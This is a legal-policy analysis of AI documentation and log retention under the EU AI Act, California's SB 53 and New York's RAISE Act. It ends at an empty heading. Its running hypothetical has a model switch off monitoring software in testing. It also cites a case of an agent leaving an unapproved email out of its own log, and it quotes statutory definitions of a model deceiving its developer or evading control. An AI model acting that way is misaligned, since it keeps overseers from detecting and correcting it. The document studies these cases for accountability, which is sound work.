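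Article 18 requires each Member State to determine how the documents stay available if a provider or representative on its territory goes bankrupt or ceases its activity before the ten years are over. The article does not specify who should hold the file or pay for its storage. AESIA maintains that the provider or its representative must keep the documentation for ten years even after bankruptcy or dissolution, which a dissolved company cannot do.

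The agency's guide describes one practical precaution in a worked example. A start-up with a system for employee promotions keeps its file on a wiki, backs it up to the cloud and deposits the access details with a notary for ten years. If the start-up closed, an authority could still find the file, provided that someone kept paying for the storage.

The AI Office can also order some companies to keep more than the five classes. The Office is generally the sole supervisor of a system that a company builds on its own model. It may order that company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, and may fine the company if it disobeys.

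Such an order could cover staff messages, so it is better for preserving evidence than the Commission's power to request documents about models. But it could have saved the engineer's message only if it had arrived before the chat system deleted the message, and officials would have needed a reason to look that early.

### Systems that change after release

Developers often update AI systems after release, and Article 18 does not specify how updates affect the ten-year retention period. Suppose a company first sells a recruitment assistant on 1 March 2028 and is still selling an updated version in 2040. If the period runs from the first sale, it ends on 1 March 2038, while the product is still on sale.

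The company would still need a current file in 2040, because Article 11 requires it to keep the documentation up to date. Keeping older material is less clearly required, because Article 18, like Article 53, does not mention superseded versions. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes, so the file should at least include a history of the system. An authority could also argue that "all test reports" includes the old ones, but that argument would not cover old explanations of design choices.

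A substantial modification probably starts a new ten-year period. Article 43 requires a system that has already passed a conformity assessment to undergo another after such a modification. The Act thus treats the modified system much like a new product, and it would be odd if the provider could discard evidence from the new assessment ten years after the original product was first sold.

The Omnibus offers some support for counting from the first sale instead, because one of its recitals uses the date of the first unit of a given "type and model" to determine whether a system benefits from the transitional rules. But the recital concerns only those rules, and a significant design change ends the benefit. Restarting the period after a substantial modification therefore seems the better reading. Even then, if a system receives a long series of small updates and none of them is substantial,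 there may be only one period, counted from the first sale.

### Later dates, lighter rules and cost

Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to safety components and regulated products. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that Member States had been slow to set up their authorities.

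Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, which gives companies a reason to release early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws give equivalent protection, and in those cases it can limit Article 18's file requirement along with other duties. For some AI in medical devices, the device maker's own file might then replace the AI Act file.

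Small and medium-sized firms, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may submit the technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission must produce. Independent small and medium-sized firms may also simplify parts of their quality management system. Neither concession shortens the ten-year retention period. A frontier developer is unlikely to qualify, but a start-up that builds a hiring tool on the developer's model might, and the start-up's simplified file could be the main record of why anyone considered the model suitable for hiring.

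The legislators justified the delay partly by cost. They describe the compliance burden as heavier than expected and say that keeping the original date would have risked significantly increasing implementation costs. They give no figure for either, so the Omnibus can't be used to compare the cost of a ten-year file with its value as evidence. Storage is probably a small part of that cost, since the provider would have to test the system and write the documentation even if it could delete the file after a year.

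### When the invented company's file expires

The expiry date depends on what the company put on the market on 1 March 2028.

| Product and later events | Who keeps the file | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment assistant, no substantial modification | The company | 1 March 2038 |
| Recruitment assistant, with a substantially modified version placed on the market on 1 September 2029 | The company | 1 September 2039 for the new version, if the modification starts a new period |
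| General assistant that clearly excludes hiring, which a bank puts into service for hiring on 1 June 2028 | The bank | 1 June 2038 |
| Safety component of a medical device, design unchanged | Nobody, under the AI Act | No date |

The withdrawal on 1 March 2030 does not change any of these dates. Any file that exists should still be available when the customer sues in 2031.

The medical component needs no file because the company released it five months before the duties for regulated products begin. If the company significantly changed the design after 2 August 2028, it would have to prepare a full file. That file would date from the redesign, so an investigator would have to rely on the records that medical device law requires to learn what the company believed at the original release.

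## Automatic event logs under the EU AI Act

An investigator can learn from the ten-year file how a company designed and tested a high-risk system, but needs the system's event log to find out what it did to a particular person on a particular day. The system writes this log automatically while it runs. The AI Act requires such logs but lets the company decide most of their contents and delete them after as little as six months.

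### What the system must be able to record

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This duty concerns the product's design and applies from the same dates as the technical file requirement. Other articles cover keeping the logs.

The log must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

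- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Replacing the underlying model might be such a change, so the log should show when it happened.

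The Act fixes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The log of such a system must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

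If the police stopped a man because of a false match, he could use these entries to find out which image the system had matched, which database it had checked, and who had confirmed the match. The minimum does not include the input of searches that found no match, so an investigator could not use the minimum entries alone to work out how many wanted people the system missed.

Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the Act sets no minimum log content for any other use on its high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring. The Act's three purposes for logging all concern the system as a whole, so a company could log enough to serve them and still be unable to tell which step produced a contested decision.

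The provider of a hiring tool might log every applicant's score, or it might log only sudden rises in the error rate, reasoning that these are the events that reveal a risk. The aai-institute's online guide *Record-keeping* interprets the purposes of logging as finding inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, detecting drift (a gradual change in the data or in performance) and monitoring operation. A company could do much of this with statistics alone, but a rejected applicant would find no record of her own case in them, however soon she looked.

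### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Neither article specifies a start date, but the natural reading is that the six months run separately for each entry, from the day the system records it.

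Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The provider of a recruitment tool probably controls the log if the tool runs on the provider's servers, and the customer does if it runs the tool on its own machines. A frontier developer that only supplies the model inside another company's tool is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so neither article requires it to keep its own record of the calls it answered. Mahale observes that a system may span several outside services without any one company holding the whole record. If the tool's provider asks, its written agreement with the model's supplier could require the supplier to keep a record of its calls.

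Providers that are financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. The retention period may be longer under that law, but its rules on how much detail to record were not written with AI systems in mind.

An authority can obtain the logs from a provider by making a reasoned request under Article 21, but it receives only what the provider chose to record and still has.

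### When harm surfaces after a year

The Act requires companies to keep documentation twenty times as long as logs. Suppose a company's recruitment assistant gives a low score to an applicant with a foreign degree on 1 June 2029. The company may delete the log entry on 1 December 2029. If the applicant reads in June 2030 that the assistant marked down people with foreign degrees, the record of her score may already be gone.

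An investigator can still consult the technical file, including its test results on sample CVs, until 1 March 2038. But the file does not show what score this applicant received, which version of the system produced it, or whether a recruiter looked at the result.

Article 19 requires logs to be kept for an appropriate period of at least six months. A rejected applicant could argue that the appropriate period for a hiring tool lasts as long as applicants can bring a claim. That seems a sensible reading, but the article contains no such rule, and a company that wanted to delete logs early would cite the six-month minimum.

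The short retention period also weakens other rights and duties in the Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 has given people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that harms them. Mahale notes that this right began sixteen months before anyone had a duty to keep the logs that could support an explanation. When that duty begins in December 2027, it will guarantee logs only for decisions less than six months old. Article 73 requires providers to investigate serious incidents and, until they have told the authorities, forbids them to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If an incident comes to light late, the company may already have lawfully deleted the log.

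Logs can also show what a developer could have known. If the model in the invented example had kept switching off monitoring software at customers' offices in the summer of 2028, the entries would show when the company first had a warning. The company could have deleted all those entries by the spring of 2029, before the damage on 1 June.

### One applicant's log entry

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for the provider of a CV-screening system. The system uses another company's general-purpose model. Its five stages are extracting information from the CV, converting it into numbers that a computer can compare, scoring the applicant against the job description, drawing up a shortlist, and having a recruiter make the decision.

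For Article 12, they ask whether the log records only metadata (facts about an event, such as its time) or the full content, including the CV. They also ask whether it records each call to the outside model and that model's version. An entry for the scoring stage that answered these questions might look like this:

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 June 2029, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Versions | Assistant 2.3, underlying model of 12 May 2029, prompt template 14 |
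| Input reference | Application 88213, job 5120, CV hash 9c41…e7 |
| Output | 61 points out of 100, ranked 43rd of 250, shortlist of 40 |
| Human override | None. Recruiter 17 approved the shortlist at 11:02 without opening this CV |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The recruiter acted almost two hours after the scoring, so a real system would probably write the last field as a separate entry with the same application number.

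This entry would be useful to the applicant because it shows that she missed the shortlist by three places, that the company had changed the model less than three weeks earlier, and that nobody had looked at her CV. A log containing only the score might also satisfy Article 12. As *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues, a record can meet the letter of the logging duty and still fail to show that a person could effectively oversee the system.

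Even the fuller entry does not show why she got 61 points. To investigate that, someone would have to run her CV through the same version of the model again.

Some of the questions that Punzi and colleagues ask would turn the log into evidence of what people knew. They ask, for example, about the time between the first warning of a risk and a deployer's decision to suspend the system, and about how the provider records its reasons for linking the system to a serious incident. Article 12 does not expressly require either record.

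The cost of storage depends mainly on whether the company keeps the content. Suppose customers submit 20,000 applications a day, or 3.66 million over the 183 days from 1 June to 1 December. For each application, the system writes five log entries, one per stage, of 2 kilobytes (KB) each, for a total of 10 KB. The CV file adds 300 KB, and the text sent to and from the model adds 100 KB.

- Metadata only: 3.66 million × 10 KB = 36.6 gigabytes (GB)
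- Full content: 3.66 million × 410 KB = about 1,500 GB, or 1.5 terabytes (TB)

If storage costs two US cents per gigabyte a month, keeping the full content of the latest six months costs about $30 a month, and keeping ten years of it, about 30 TB, would cost about $600 a month. Backups and search tools would multiply these figures, but for a company of this size the cost of storage is a poor reason to delete the log after six months.

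### When the system is an agent

An agent is an AI system that chooses its own next steps and uses outside tools to carry them out. Suppose the company replaces its fixed stages with an agent that takes 40 steps per applicant, each with one call to the model and one to a tool. The agent might open the applicant's portfolio, check her dates of employment, and email her a question. At 2 KB per call, the 80 calls increase the metadata from 10 KB to 160 KB per application.

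The full content can grow much faster, because at each step an agent commonly sends the model everything it has gathered so far. If each of 40 steps adds 5 KB of text, a log that stores the model's whole input every time holds 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 KB of text per applicant. A log that stores each new piece only once holds 40 × 5 = 200 KB.

| What the log holds for 183 days | Fixed stages | Agent |
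|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 37 GB | 586 GB |
| Metadata, CV and each piece of text once | 1.5 TB | 2.4 TB |
| Metadata, CV and the model's whole input at every step | Not applicable | 16.7 TB |

These amounts are still affordable. Deciding what an agent's log should contain is harder. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes agent logs, which cover model interactions, tool use and messages between agents, from ordinary software logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also capture reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not specify a log of an agent's session.

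When several agents share a task, their messages to one another may reveal more than their calls to a model. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports this from finance, where US lenders must give a refused customer the principal reasons. Practitioners had to record what passed between the agents to find out which documents had contributed to a refusal. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), no single log captures the complete decision in such systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that somebody has to match entries from different agents, whose clocks may disagree and which may be run by different companies. Article 12 does not assign that work to anyone, while the Singapore Consensus assigns it to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents.

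An agent may also act without leaving a log entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email with an attachment. The agent's log lists three such emails and its digital signatures are valid, but the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, delivered four from the agent's account.

Zhao proves that no check of the agent's log alone could establish the firm's claim. If the agent sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log, the log is identical to that of an agent that never sent one. An auditor therefore needs another record that would reveal the missing email and that the agent does not write, such as the gateway's. That record must be accurate and complete, and even then it may not show whether the agent sent an email. In Zhao's case, a person could have sent the fourth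 email from the same account. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events but does not require a second record to check them against.

A complete list of steps may still not reveal which one caused the outcome. Mahale demonstrates this with a small artificial system. One step retrieves a fact. A later step acts on the fact nine times out of ten and does the opposite otherwise, depending on a random draw. The outcome depends equally on the fact and on the action. An investigator can test the influence of the retrieval by changing the fact, replaying the later step with the same random draw, and comparing the outcomes. When the later step did the opposite, the fact's direct effect on the outcome and its effect through the action cancel exactly, so the test gives zero even though the retrieval influenced the outcome.

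The investigator can recognise such a false zero only if the log contains the random draw, so Mahale proposes recording it. It is unclear how often the problem occurs in practice. Mahale has designed an experiment to test whether a real system's logs identify the steps that caused its decisions, but has not run it.

### Logging standards

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. A harmonised European standard provides a presumption of conformity only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Mahale found no such reference for any standard under the AI Act in September 2026.

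Two logging standards were close to completion: the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, which builds on it. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the international standard defines common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information, for use alongside a company's risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the Act and can give rise to the presumption of conformity.

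The vote on the draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Zhao reports that on 28 August 2026 the final draft had entered its last formal stage before publication, and that the European standard was "under approval" on 29 September. iTeh Standards listed 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. That would leave providers of hiring tools less than six months before their duties begin.

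It is uncertain how much detail the European standard will add. The Commission asked the standards bodies to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". Mahale objects that this is circular, because the Act leaves the content of logs to the standard and the Commission's request refers the standards bodies back to the Act. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), does have separate clauses on events that signal hazards, on possible substantial modifications, and on storage and retention. According to its introduction, it provides "requirements for how to determine exactly which events are logged". This suggests that the standard will give companies a method for choosing events and leave at least part of the choice to them.

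### The conflict with data protection

A log that can help a rejected applicant also contains personal data about her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) concludes from these two principles that companies need a policy for deleting logs as well as for keeping them.

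The conflict is mild during the first six months because the company has a legal duty to keep the log, although data-protection law can override Article 19. After six months, a company that keeps full entries needs another justification, such as defending itself against likely claims. The mere possibility of a future investigation is probably too vague to justify holding ten years of CVs and scores, which at 20,000 applications a day would cover about 73 million applications. A thief could do a lot of harm with these records, and most of the applicants will never complain.

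Companies have three main ways to reduce the conflict. One is to use pseudonyms, replacing each name with a code and storing the key separately. Under the GDPR, however, entries that the company can still connect to a person remain personal data. If the company destroys the key, it may be free to keep the entries, but the applicant may no longer be able to find hers. If she can still find it by quoting her application number, the company can probably use that number to identify her.

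Another is to store hashes of documents instead of the documents themselves. The sample entry contains a hash of the CV. If the applicant produces her CV in 2031, the company can compute its hash and confirm that the assistant scored that file. The method fails if she has edited or re-saved the file, or if nobody has kept the CV. Hashes of short, guessable items such as email addresses also offer little privacy, because anyone with a list of addresses can compute their hashes and look for a match.

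The third is tiered retention, which means removing detail as the log ages. The invented company might keep full content for six months, pseudonymous entries for three years and monthly totals for ten. Three years of metadata at 10 KB per application would take up about 219 GB. Agents make log data harder to sort because their tool calls may pick up emails and other people's data that no one planned to collect. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, proving cryptographically who authorised an action without revealing the underlying data is still an open research problem.

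Under these tiers, the entry of 1 June 2029 would last until 1 June 2032. An applicant who sued in 2031 could use it to show her score, the model version and that the recruiter had not opened her CV. She could use the hash to prove which file the assistant had read. To test whether her foreign degree had lowered the score, she would also need the model, which the company withdrew in 2030 and may no longer have.

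## Retention duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The European ten-year retention periods start when a model or system goes on the market. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have started the period when a model was taken off the market, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a bill with the same rule a year later. Both states then adopted a much narrower duty, which requires a developer to keep for five years any text it redacts from the documents it publishes.

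### The rule in California's vetoed bill

Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). It mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The bill would have required developers to adopt a written safety and security protocol, the forerunner of today's frontier AI framework, before training such a model.

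The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) applied one retention period to several records. The developer had to keep each of them for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years:

- the unredacted protocol, with records and dates of every revision
- information on the specific tests and results that the developer used to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties
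- the unredacted report of an independent auditor, whom the developer had to hire every year from 2026

Under this formula, a developer could not discard its records on a model still in use. It had to record its tests "as and when reasonably possible" and in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. An account compiled years later would probably not have satisfied the timing requirement. The Attorney General could see the unredacted protocol and audit report on request. The bill gave the Attorney General no such right to the test records, although the auditor could see any unredacted material the audit required.

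SB 1047 would also have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance that assessed the harms the model might cause and described the materials the officer had reviewed. The statement would have been evidence of what that officer knew. If the invented company's statement had listed the final safety report but no test logs, an investigator would have known that the officer relied on a summary.

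A developer needed a protocol before it began training a model. If it then shelved the model without making it available, the five-year retention period had no start date.

### New York's first version

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and adopted the formula with few changes. Section 1421 of bill S6953-B, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to keep the unredacted protocol and its dated revisions "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years". For the same period, the developer had to keep information on every test used in an assessment that the Act or the developer's own protocol required, along with the results, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

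A changed definition could make New York's retention period longer than California's. This text defined "deploy" to include using a model, except for purposes such as training, evaluation and legal compliance. If the hypothetical company had stopped selling its model on 1 March 2030 but its own staff had kept using it until 1 September 2031, the company would have had to keep the records until five years later, 1 September 2036.

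The Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could demand the protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. Neither had an express right to the test records. An earlier print of the bill on the New York State Senate's website had required annual audits and retention of the audit report, but the version the legislature passed required neither. To get the test results, an official would have had to use general investigative powers, and an injured customer could have requested them in discovery.

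The Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to $10 million from a company that discarded the records early, or up to $30 million if the company had already violated section 1421. The same maximums would have applied to violations of the section's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Even this version did not require a developer to record why it released a model, or who had objected.

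### What SB 53 makes developers write

SB 53, Wiener's second bill, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces.

Subdivision (a) requires a large frontier developer to cover ten subjects in its frontier AI framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The act lets the company decide what these policies say but requires it to follow them. A vague framework is therefore safer for a developer than a precise one, because an outsider would struggle to show that the company had broken it.

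Subdivision (c) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

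Under subdivision (d), a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of internal-use risk every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The developer cannot delete the state's copy, which is an advantage over records it keeps itself. The act does not require the developer to keep the full assessment behind the summary.

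An earlier draft of SB 53 came closer to requiring developers to record a decision. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes a version that would have required a developer whose release posed a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for going ahead, how it reached the decision, and the limits of the assessments it relied on. The enacted text has no such requirement. Even under the earlier draft, the invented company might have avoided the requirement by maintaining that its release posed no catastrophic risk, but it would at least have had to take a position on that question.

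SB 53's whistleblower chapter creates one possible record of dissent. A large developer must let staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act anonymously within the company. It must update the whistleblower monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

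If the engineer had used this channel on 10 February 2028 instead of the staff chat, her warning would have reached the board within about three months, though possibly after the 1 March release. The directors could not later have claimed that nobody told them. But the act sets no retention period for these reports either.

### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and its definition depends on another term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

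- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon
- by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would count as theft, extortion, assault or murder if a human did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A critical safety incident is then any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
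- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53. In both states, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt, unless it fits another part of the definition. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 did not require that anyone be hurt for stolen weights to count.

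The engineer's finding that the model had twice switched off the monitoring software is closest to the last kind of incident, but the company could dispute each element. Switching off software openly may not be deceptive. The test may have been designed to see whether the model would do it. Two occurrences in a laboratory may not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's first version was broader. It covered the critical failure of any technical control, and autonomous model behavior that no user had requested, if either provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A control failure counted whether or not the model had deceived anyone.

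California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report contains the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Both states exempt the report from their public-records laws.

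Neither state requires the developer to attach test logs, preserve the evidence behind the report, or document a decision not to report. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event, and when they decided whether to report it. That record would greatly help an investigator, but the statute does not require it.

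### The five-year clause

SB 53's only retention duty is in section 22757.12(f), which requires a developer that makes redactions to "retain the unredacted information for five years". The clause leaves four practical questions either unresolved or resolved in the developer's favour.

The statute does not say when the five-year retention period begins. The duty arises from redacting a published document, so the natural reading is that the period runs from publication. A developer could then discard the redacted part of a safety report while the model was still on sale. One could also argue that the period begins when the developer takes the document off its website, since it relies on the redaction until then. A cautious company would count from the later date, but the text does not require this.

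SB 53 also doesn't give anyone a right to demand the removed text. SB 1047 let the Attorney General see the unredacted protocol on request, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar rule. Under SB 53, an official can read the company's description of what it removed and why, but can verify that explanation only through general investigative powers or discovery in a lawsuit.

SB 53's penalty section does not mention retention. It allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation against a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a forbidden misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General might argue that a redacted document is "compliant" only as long as the developer keeps the redacted text. That argument seems weak, because the document met every requirement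 when the developer published it.

If a company voluntarily promised in its framework to keep unredacted copies, that promise would be easier to enforce than the statutory duty, because failing to comply with the framework is among the violations that the penalty section lists. A company that realised this would have a reason not to make the promise. Smaller frontier developers must also keep what they redact, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

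The clause covers test data only if the developer put the data in a document for publication and then removed it. It does not cover emails, meeting notes, objections, or raw test logs that never appeared in a draft for publication.

This gives a developer a reason to leave sensitive details out from the start. Suppose the invented company's draft transparency report had a paragraph on the monitoring software. If the company redacted the paragraph in the published report, it would have to describe the redaction, justify it as far as secrecy allowed, and keep the paragraph for five years. If a manager instead rewrote the summary without the paragraph, the company would have no redaction to explain and no duty to keep the text. The company could be punished if the shorter summary was misleading, but someone would first have to discover that the paragraph had existed.

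### What New York repealed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to SB 53, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. She signed the amending law, S8828, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

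The amending text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals all of Article 44-B, the part of the General Business Law that contained the original Act, and replaces it with a new article. The new article drops the duty to record and keep tests and results. It also drops the duty to keep a complete protocol with its dated revisions, and the officials' right to see that protocol. Its only retention duty, in section 1421(5)(b), repeats California's clause on redacted information and, like that clause, gives no starting date.

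| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete protocol or framework, with past versions | Availability plus five years | Deployment plus five years | No duty |
| Test procedures and results | Availability plus five years | Deployment plus five years | No duty |
| Audit report | Availability plus five years | No audit | No audit |
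| Text redacted from published documents | Kept as part of the complete protocol and audit report | Kept as part of the complete protocol | Five years, no starting date |
| Officials' right to the unredacted protocol or framework on request | Yes | Yes, subject to federal law | None stated |

The maximum fines also fell to a tenth of the earlier figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The list of punishable failures matches California's, so it omits failure to retain records. Under the June text, a company that destroyed its unredacted protocol early would have risked a fine of up to $10 million. Under the new article, a company that destroys redacted passages early appears to face no penalty unless it also broke its own framework.

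The amendment also changed which developers have the heavier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) records that the June text applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended Act uses revenue instead. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on training and earned almost nothing would have been a large developer under the June text, but it is not a large frontier developer under the amended Act. It still has to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it does not have to write a framework or summarize its risk assessments.

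The June text of the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it. On 27 March, she signed the amendment that postponed the start to 1 January 2027. For about a week, New York developers may therefore have technically had a duty to keep test records.

### The invented company under the old rule and the new

Suppose the invented company published two redacted documents, the framework in force at the model's release (published on 1 June 2027) and its transparency report (published on 1 March 2028). The table assumes that the new five-year period runs from publication and that the company ended its own use of the model when it withdrew the model on 1 March 2030.

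| Record | SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted passages of the framework or protocol | 1 March 2035 | 1 June 2032 |
| The rest of that framework or protocol | 1 March 2035 | No date |
| Redacted passages of the transparency report | No such report | 1 March 2033 |
| Test procedures and results | 1 March 2035 | No duty |
| The engineer's chat message | No duty | No duty |

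Because this model was on sale for only two years, the difference in dates is modest, and the redacted passages should still exist under either rule when the customer sues in 2031. The difference is larger for a product sold for longer. If the company had sold the model until 1 March 2036, the old formula would have required it to keep the file until 1 March 2041, while the new one would have let it discard the redacted parts of its safety report three years before the last sale.

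The customer loses more from the missing test records. Under the old rule, her lawyers could have asked in 2031 for instructions detailed enough to repeat the company's tests. If an expert had followed them and the monitoring software had gone off again, the customer would have had strong evidence that the company could have seen the problem before release, even without the engineer's message. The expert would still have needed the model, and neither formula required the company to keep the weights. The company might also have argued that the failure was a side effect and not a "test result" used in its assessment. But it would still have had to keep the test procedure on file.

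Under the new rule, the customer can demand the test records only if the company kept them. The company breaks no duty by deleting them unless it should have foreseen a lawsuit at the time.

### New York's new office

California assigned the handling of reports to an existing emergency-management agency. New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) for this purpose within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT opened its online registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). WRFA, a local radio station, had reported in September that registration would start in November (*AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026).

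From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

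An investigator could use these statements to find out who controlled a model in a given year, which is useful when a company has been sold or broken up. They contain nothing about safety decisions.

After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. The larger penalties require the Attorney General to sue, and she announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as the National Law Review notes. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson would not detail how the registration rule would be enforced. It also describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' safety frameworks.

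New York's office has more control than California's over what it receives. A large developer needs the New York office's agreement to submit its summaries of internal-use risk on a schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California it only has to announce the schedule. According to the National Law Review guide, the department's current guidance, which is not a regulation, sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. If the first period is the first quarter of 2027, the first summaries are due by 30 April.

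The office may also make rules to implement the Act, and could probably use this power to specify when the five-year period for redacted information begins. Its power to restore the duty to keep test records is less clear. The Act lets the office consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" and gives examples, such as information after a critical safety incident and the submission of frameworks to the office, but retention is not among them.

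The office could get around this by requiring developers to report certain test results to it. This would help an outsider reconstruct a decision more than a retention duty would, because the state would hold the evidence. But the state would also have to store detailed instructions for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, and officials might reasonably not want to hold them.

Reports sent to one state could be more useful if other states could read them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

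### The case for narrowing, and against it

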